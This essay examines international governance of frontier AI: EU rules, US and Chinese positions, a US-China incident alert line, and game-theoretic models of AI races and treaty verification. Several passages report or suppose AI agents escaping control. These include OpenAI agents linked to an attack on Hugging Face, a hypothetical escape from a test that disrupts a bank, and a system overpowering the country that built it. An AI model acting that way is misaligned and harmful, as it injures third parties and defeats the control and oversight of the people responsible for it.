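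The US government could act at any of the three stages. In June 2026, its order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models led the company to switch both models off for everyone. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), a press release from an industry group, called this a "reckoning" for Europe's dependence on American providers and demanded a summit on technological sovereignty. In the worked case, Europe likewise can't stop the training or make the developer offer the model to Europeans.

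If the developer changed its mind a year later and entered the European market, it would have to give the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The Commission could then examine the model's parameters, demand changes, impose a fine or order a withdrawal. No body in any of the three proposals can do these things today. The EU's power depends on the developer wanting European customers, and this developer was at first prepared to do without them.

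### Can EU law be a template for international rules?

Some advocates of stricter rules hope to build on the EU's existing ones. In the November open letter, The Future Society, Stuart Russell and others ask for both full enforcement of EU law and support for Canada's board, as Uuk reports. Ursula von der Leyen signed the September statement and has said that Europe will work with countries including Canada on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security, according to Narcity. She and the letter's signatories treat European enforcement and international cooperation as parts of the same effort, though they do not propose the Act as the text of a treaty.

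The practical case for using the Code is strong. It already sets out what counts as a serious incident, how soon a company must report it and what outside evaluators may see, so negotiators would not have to decide these from scratch. Most of the leading American developers have also signed at least its safety chapter. The September statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, includes a request for "governments and regional organisations" to develop common standards, which gives the EU a clear opportunity to offer its own.

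The Code also depends less than the Act on a model being placed on the market. Its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. Governments could apply this procedure from the start of any large training run, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model in Europe. Under such a rule, the developer in the worked case would have had to assess the model before its employees began using it.

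Others think that regulation should begin before the point of sale. Lawrence Chan argued in a 2025 essay for METR, *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*, that testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, but that an AI model can cause harm earlier if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it. MIRI's researchers take this reasoning much further by proposing rules that apply to chips and training. On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. That work would take place inside the companies, possibly with models that nobody else can use.

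*Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick, traces the law to the EU's traditional rules on product safety. Pistillo describes an odd result that those origins could produce. If the Act didn't cover internal use of general-purpose models, a developer's Paris office might have duties for a modest specialised tool but none for the far more powerful general model its staff used alongside it. He offers this as a reason to interpret the Act broadly, and it is also a good reason not to copy the Act's scope into an international agreement.

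A rule on development, however, needs the consent of the governments where the training takes place, above all the United States and China. It also needs ways of checking compliance that nobody has yet tried on a large scale. The EU could pass and enforce a market rule without either. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch would rely on tougher enforcement of existing law instead of a new agreement, but that would do little about the developer in this case, which may not have broken any law.

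The Code is therefore a better starting point for an agreement on testing and incident reports than for one that limits development. A Canadian evaluator could use its methods as easily as a European one, and governments could replace the references to the EU market. But the Code lets each developer choose the level of risk it will accept and decide whether its own model stays below that level. Countries could accept this if they only wanted to compare test results, but to limit development they would have to agree on a common level of risk and let someone other than the developer refuse permission.

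## Where the main governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has offered to let an outside body forbid its companies from training a model. In September 2026 they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which is far less than the EU is asking for. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America worry at least as much about being left without AI as about its dangers.

| Government | What it wants internationally | What it has done at home |
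|---|---|---|
| United States | No global control of AI; limited rules agreed with China | Voluntary accord with six companies; export controls on chips |
| China | The UN as the main forum; wider access to AI | Binding rules for AI services offered to the public |
| European Union | A global pact on frontier AI | The AI Act; plans for large computing centres |
| United Kingdom | A political agreement in the G20 | A government institute that tests models; no general AI law |
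| France | Common tests, and AI developed in every region | Applies the AI Act; supports French developers |
| India | Voluntary cooperation and wider access | Guidelines and subsidised computing |
| Brazil | Regulation of large technology companies, with a central role for the UN | An AI bill, which the Senate passed in 2024 |

### The United States

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to encourage the technology and to watch it closely, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the term includes ordinary chatbots, unlike the "superintelligence" that some campaigners want to ban.

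The Trump administration held this policy before the speech. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

Trump accepts some rules. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Fox News that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins". If that is right, a country that slows down alone risks a permanent economic and military disadvantage.

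Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the talks with China, says that criminals and others are using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His argument has force because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers find them, so a country whose best model was a year behind could be exposed for that year. American restraint would also do nothing about Chinese models that are already available.

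The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because being ahead of China does not protect anyone from an American company's own agents. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack people see comes from Chinese models, which overlooks OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. If the United States leads "by a lot", as Trump claims, it can also spend a few months on testing without losing its lead, which a country with a small lead may feel unable to do.

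Trump's main step at home is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Under the Illinois law, by contrast, a large developer that dropped its outside auditor could be fined from 2028.

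The administration has tried to stop states from passing such laws. It argues that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules, and that a few large states should not decide policy for the whole country. Congress has been reluctant to help. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

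An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its law on frontier AI the following year. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is less convincing for frontier AI than for, say, hiring software, because the three state laws on frontier models are very similar. It would become more convincing if other states passed different laws.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Voters' concerns about AI and data centres were part of the reason, according to voter surveys that Uuk mentions. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, can hold hearings, refuse to override state laws and attach conditions to government spending. But Trump can veto a bill on AI, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A formal treaty would need a president willing to submit it and the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

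Some Democrats want to go much further than the EU. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her demand is not party policy, and a majority elected partly on opposition to data centres may care more about electricity bills than rogue AI agents.

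### American pressure on EU rules

The Trump administration objects to European regulation of American companies as well as to global rules. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. In November, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. A month later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

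American officials say these laws work as trade barriers. The rules fall mostly on American companies because those companies lead the market, and fines are based on worldwide turnover, which includes sales outside Europe. The Commission replies that the same rules apply to every company and that the EU has the right to make its own laws. A European company with the same products would have the same duties, but there are few such companies.

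In late November 2026, in a trade dispute unrelated to technology, the United States proposed new tariffs on EU goods, accusing the EU of producing more than the market can absorb. Ditte Juul Jørgensen, the EU's director-general for trade, replied that Europe suffers from excess capacity elsewhere and does not cause it, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. The two sides were also preparing to resume official talks about China after a break of more than two years.

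It is hard to tell how much American pressure has changed the AI Act. The delay to the high-risk rules suited American companies, but the missing standards and lobbying by European businesses could explain it on their own. The EU did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most directly. Pressure may have more influence on enforcement, because the Commission can decline to open a case without giving a reason.

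### China

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public there is responsible for any illegal content the service generates. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

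China checks many chatbots before launch, which the EU does not. The checks are largely about controlling information, since the rules require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid attacks on the state. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exclude AI that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, which leaves much the same gap for internal use that the AI Act may have. A separate framework that Chinese authorities published in 2024 and revised in 2025 discusses loss of human control, but companies need not follow it.

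The Chinese government wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI internationally. In September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for the world. He answered that China supports a "fair and equitable" global system with the UN at its centre, but also called the talks with Washington an important pathway, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

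In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. The organisation would help countries share technology and skills and coordinate their rules, rather than inspect frontier developers. It appeals to governments outside the G7 and the network of AI safety institutes. It would also give China a leading role in setting the agenda, and would do little about the most capable Chinese models unless China agreed to let others examine them.

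China did not join the September statement on frontier AI. Its preference for the UN does not fully explain this, because the statement asked UN members to consider the new institution. Chinese officials may be wary of thresholds and checks designed mostly by American allies while the United States restricts China's access to chips. But Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

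### The talks between the United States and China

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, and China did not say at first whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the alert system and hold a regular dialogue. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

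The two governments describe the dialogue differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Setting | A new dialogue, set up at Trump's direction | Part of the existing trade consultations |
| Content | Warnings of serious incidents, methods for testing models before release, human judgement | Communication on safety risks; keeping AI under human control |
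| Military use | Humans must be involved in major military actions | Xi spoke of human control in general |
| Chips | A separate matter; controls tightened in November | Opposes the controls |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials have continued to say "artificial intelligence" in their own statements. The dialogue's link to trade talks may matter more than this difference in wording. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, as Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If the two remain linked, a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

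American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but they did not turn that meeting into a regular series.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan in a speech on 10 November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the United States and China expected to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to set up a direct line for prompt warnings. He also wanted no one to have illusions about their rivalry, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. A week later, it was still unclear how serious an incident would have to be to trigger a warning, who would staff the line and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

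A warning line could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose agents from an American company escaped from a test and disrupted a bank in Shanghai. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. US officials could use the line to explain what had happened and help the bank stop the agents.

But a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and in a similar case the American government might have nothing to report for that long. The line would be much more useful if both countries required their developers to monitor their agents and report incidents quickly. It also depends on the other side answering. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

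After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Under Biden, the two countries had already agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers far more weapons but is much vaguer.

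The governments have not yet decided which actions count as "major" or how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute on the software's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents. The United States has similar ambitions, and in September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

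It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Both governments had confirmed a date of 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days before that date, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the meeting as due that month. The article proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

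The US and China are still competing over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but has ordered few of them. Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. A Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, attributes the new rule to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which is Bessent's department. He was leading the talks on safety while the rule was being written.

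### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for pacing the development of frontier models in her State of the Union speech in September, days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the same appeal. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The AI Act does not let the Commission slow a training run, so her proposal depends on other governments or on the companies.

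Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions. Sceptics pointed out that most of the leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). The objection is fair about control over development but less so about diplomacy, because the EU has a large market and a working law, and it loses little by proposing that others slow down. Having little to lose also makes its proposal easier for Americans to dismiss.

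The EU's heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about superintelligence, and from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI. According to The Brussels Times, they will discuss AI again at Alden Biesen, in Belgium, on 5 February 2027. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said in Dublin that the EU wanted a leading position in AI as well as safe and responsible use.

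Most of the announcements in Dublin were about helping Europe catch up in AI. Report.az's *Costa* (2026) lists 19 existing "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to powerful computers, and plans for seven much larger "gigafactories". Von der Leyen expects to raise about €30 billion for the gigafactories, or a little over €4 billion each. She estimated that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion, including money for chip factories, computing capacity and advanced models. Only 37% of EU companies used AI in 2025, though 66% of Finnish companies did.

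Most of the chips in these centres will probably be American designs made in Taiwan. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could also cut foreigners off from American models, when it barred them from two of Anthropic's. The EU has one strong source of leverage, because chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML. But a bill in Congress could require ASML to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, and EU trade ministers have discussed it, according to UA.News.

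Investing in European AI developers would give the EU alternative models if the US withdrew access to American ones, and people who understand the technology it regulates. But a government that has spent billions on its own frontier companies may be less willing to restrict them. France, Germany and Italy showed this reluctance in 2023 when they opposed binding duties for general-purpose models.

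After the American elections, the Commission renewed its push for a global pact. It hopes that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Henna Virkkunen said Brussels was also working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Congress cannot negotiate a pact on the president's behalf, so until 2029 its main contribution might be to pass laws similar enough to European rules for a later agreement to build on.

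### The United Kingdom, France and Canada

The British government has built one of the world's best-known institutes for testing AI, but has avoided a general AI law. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. By autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's case for a G20 compact would be stronger if Britain had turned its commitments into law.

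Trade is one reason for British caution. In September 2025 the UK and the United States signed a technology deal, and American companies promised to invest billions of pounds in British data centres. In December the United States suspended the deal in a dispute over British trade policy, including the UK's tax on digital services. A law on frontier models would apply mostly to the same American companies. Britain also needs to stay on good terms with them because its AI Security Institute relies on them for access to their models.

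Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wants France to compete in AI and to help govern it. He told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models. He said countries must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He accepted that a race to build frontier models was under way and said France would take part, but called for more cooperation on AI in defence, space and cybersecurity. France's initiative, the Paris Call, fits this approach because shared tests and incident reports would not hold back French companies.

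Canada signed the September statement and has proposed an international stability board for AI. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more reserved when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort. He pointed to planned Canadian rules on chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). A middle-sized country can fund research on its own, but it needs the US government or the companies to agree to a board that examines American models.

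### India and the countries that want access

India has not passed a general AI law, and the guidelines it published in November 2025 recommend relying mainly on existing laws. Its government prefers to encourage innovation and add specific rules when a problem appears. It also subsidizes AI chip rental for researchers and start-ups, and private companies have made tens of thousands of chips available under the scheme. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 reflected the same priorities.

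This is a reasonable choice for India, where AI could help overstretched courts, clinics and schools, and where few developers would reach the thresholds in the AI Act. But it leaves India dependent on other governments for safeguards in the foreign models its people use. Like the EU, India could ask for those safeguards in exchange for access to its large market, but so far it has preferred to attract AI companies.

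Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, is more hostile to them. At the General Assembly he accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, much as the AI Act does. In July 2025 Brazil hosted a summit of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and South Africa. The group's leaders called for global AI rules centred on the UN and for fairer access to the technology.

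South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned the General Assembly that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. He plans a "global AI hub" where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security. South Korea is richer and better equipped than most countries that make this argument. It has its own AI developers and produces much of the specialised memory used in AI chips.

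African governments have set out similar aims. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024 that combines safeguards with investment in data, skills and computing. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Some of these governments are concerned about safety as well as access. South Africa signed the September call for control of frontier models, and Kenya is a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes.

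António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has tried to address both concerns. He asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI skills and computing capacity, and in September he called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight to manage AI risks. Poorer countries would have more reason to accept common safety rules if the rules came with this funding.

American chip controls complicate this. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Malaysian company would need a licence to import the chips for its own data centre, while an American cloud company could build one in Malaysia without a licence and rent out the computing power. The United States has a real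 problem, because Chinese companies have used foreign data centres to get around its controls. But the rule also affects Singapore, which signed the September statement on safety, and it supports China's claim that a few countries want to keep AI for themselves.

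## Why governments that see the same risks may still not agree

The United States and China might refuse outside limits on their AI developers because they doubt the danger. But two governments that took the danger equally seriously could still fail to agree, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Two small games

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The table shows what a country gets, depending on what the other does.

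| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If racing alone pays 4, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Let p be the probability that the other country restrains. The average payoffs are:

- restraining: 3p
- racing: 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Racing is better by exactly 1, whatever p is. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

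If racing alone is worth 2, the game is a *trust dilemma*. Restraining is still worth 3p, but racing is now worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Restraining is better when 3p > p + 1, or when p is above 50%. A country that is 60% sure the other will restrain can expect 1.8 from restraining and 1.6 from racing, so it restrains. At 40% it can expect 1.2 from restraining and 1.4 from racing, so it races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government is better off winning the race than if nobody races, because the winner probably keeps control of its AI and enjoys the lead. In a trust dilemma, winning is so dangerous that a government would prefer that nobody race, but it would still rather win than let its rival win.

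*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from an assumption shared by supporters of racing, that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other. If so, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. A system that escaped control could also defeat the country that built it, and the few people in charge of one that stayed under control could overthrow their own government.

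*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments value their lead over rivals and see defeat as a more immediate danger than losing control of AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a danger shared by everyone can have no effect on a country's decision to race, because holding back does not protect a country that expects the same catastrophe whoever builds the system.

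The dispute is partly about how much safety a country gains by restraining itself. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. So the United States builds the system, but it would hold back if it were confident that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

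### Why checks matter

In the trust dilemma, neither country wants to cheat, and each races only because it fears the other will. Even imperfect checks can change a country's choice if they raise its confidence in the other's restraint from 40% to 60%. A country also needs less confidence when mutual restraint is worth more. If mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 3, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, a country restrains itself once its confidence exceeds one in nine, or about 11%.

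In the prisoner's dilemma, a country is tempted to race even when it is sure the other is holding back. Checks help only if they lead to a response. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer in time with probability q, and the other country then starts racing too, so the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating then pays 4 − 3q on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if q is above one third. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a fuller model on this idea, using illustrative payoffs, and finds that a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

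Such an agreement may not last. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing while development is paused, so catching up by cheating gets faster. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up this way, but two years later it would need less than six. Inspectors must then detect cheating sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the necessary checks cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if inspectors could detect a breach almost at once, a cheater would need to win decisively within hours.

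*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Its main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe step and an unsafe one, which was 50% longer and paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players were no more careful when that risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%. They chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only after both of their planned hypotheses had failed, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would also hurt others. The results are therefore weak evidence about governments, but they fit the idea that fear of the other side drives a race.

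### What the race model adds

Real developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winning team's safety level is 0.7, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

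A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner. The other teams then get 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table gives the results for μ = 1, using this formula and the one for teams that know everyone's capability.

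| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The danger falls when there are fewer teams or less enmity between them. Rivals could therefore make a race safer without stopping it, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects. The danger also falls when skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher μ).

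In one model of an AI race, the danger rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because two leading teams that know they are close are both tempted to take risks. Inspections would reveal these capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), a later peer-reviewed model, finds that sharing everyone's capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own, except in races where a small lead makes victory very likely. States may also learn that they are far apart and compete less.

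Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified, and its percentages are not forecasts. The teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so the model leaves out promises, inspections and punishment. In the model, all teams are equally hostile and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster hurts them all equally. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, whereas some real ones, such as securing a test environment properly, may slow it very little.

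*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If getting ahead of safety research carries little danger, the firms race. If it is very dangerous, they can restrain themselves without an agreement, and racing is no longer a stable outcome. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release. The model describes companies seeking profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

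### Disagreement about the size of the risk

The risk of disaster can determine which game governments are playing. Suppose winning a race safely is worth 4 and a disaster is worth 0. If the winner has a 10% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3.6 on average, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, racing alone is worth 2, and the game is a trust dilemma. The game changes at 25%. A government that estimated the risk at 50% would still race if it expected a less worried rival to race.

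Experts cannot tell governments how large the risk from advanced AI is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was about 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance. The survey also predates the incidents of summer 2026.

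Governments regularly take precautions against dangers they cannot measure. Shared testing would help both sides of this debate because it could show who is right.

### Military value

Armies want AI for the same reasons that make it dangerous. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because checks that prove compliance can also reveal secrets an enemy could use. AI also meets both of the conditions under which Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found agreements to be hardest: its military and civilian uses look alike, and it is spread throughout the army and the economy.

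Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI projects, and that no economy would depend on it yet. But companies now build their most capable models as general products, which makes a dangerous project hard to tell from a commercial one.

Rival governments can still reach agreements on technology with military value. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the Cold War as proof that rivals can cooperate substantially. But the superpowers could limit their missiles partly because each kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have decided a war. A small lead in AI might matter more. Limits on how AI is used are easier to agree on because both sides can keep building it. Scott Bessent said the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reports.

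### Countries without frontier developers

The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. A limit on AI training would have little effect on most other countries today, but it could make their dependence on these two permanent. The leaders' declaration at the G20's 2025 Johannesburg summit treated AI largely as a means of development, and the United States did not join it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

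Funding for poorer countries could help governments agree, and an agreement might not need every country at the start. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states and finds that a country that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the country is weak or the rivalry is moderate. An agreement between the leading countries could therefore leave some time to bring in the rest.

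### Thresholds that go out of date

Even governments that want the same agreement have to define what it covers. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) observes that the nuclear hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but that there is no common definition of an AI incident. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that dangerous capabilities may also be hard to define before a developer has built them.

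Compute limits are clearer but go out of date. An agreement could therefore use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need restrictions. Members could then update the tests without changing the treaty. They would still argue over the numbers, as France and Germany did over the AI Act's threshold.

### Laws move more slowly than models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later, in August 2026. METR measures AI progress by how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Its tasks mostly involve software. GPT-4, released in March 2023 while Parliament was still settling its position on the Act, reached about four minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos, added to METR's chart in May 2026, reached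 at least 16 hours, more than 200 times as long, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Several recent estimates suggest that the length of tasks AI models can do doubles about every four months. If that continues, models will be able to do tasks 16 times as long by the end of the 16-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. A treaty would normally also need national ratification.

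But the EU produced the Digital Omnibus and the Code of Practice in less than a year each. A treaty could also leave its details to a body that updates them every few months. Governments would have to trust that body, which is more a political problem than a problem of speed.

### Three earlier agreements

The Montreal Protocol, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention each offer a partial precedent.

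| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Stops the spread of nuclear weapons | Bans biological weapons |
| What made it possible | Few producers, substitutes, and gains even for countries acting alone | A shared superpower interest; civilian technology for countries that renounced the bomb | Doubts about the weapons' military value |
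| How members check | National reports, supported by measurements of the air | Declarations and inspections by the IAEA | No inspectors; complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Similarity to AI | A few companies make the key chips | A few countries are far ahead | Civilian and military work look alike |
| Main difference | Nothing replaces frontier AI | AI rules would also have to limit the leaders | Governments value AI highly |

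Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol on ozone before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole over Antarctica, and it took effect less than 16 months later. American officials had calculated that cutting production would prevent so many skin cancers that the United States would gain even if no other country made cuts. In the terms of the two games, restraint was the better choice whatever other countries did. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries cover the cost of complying.

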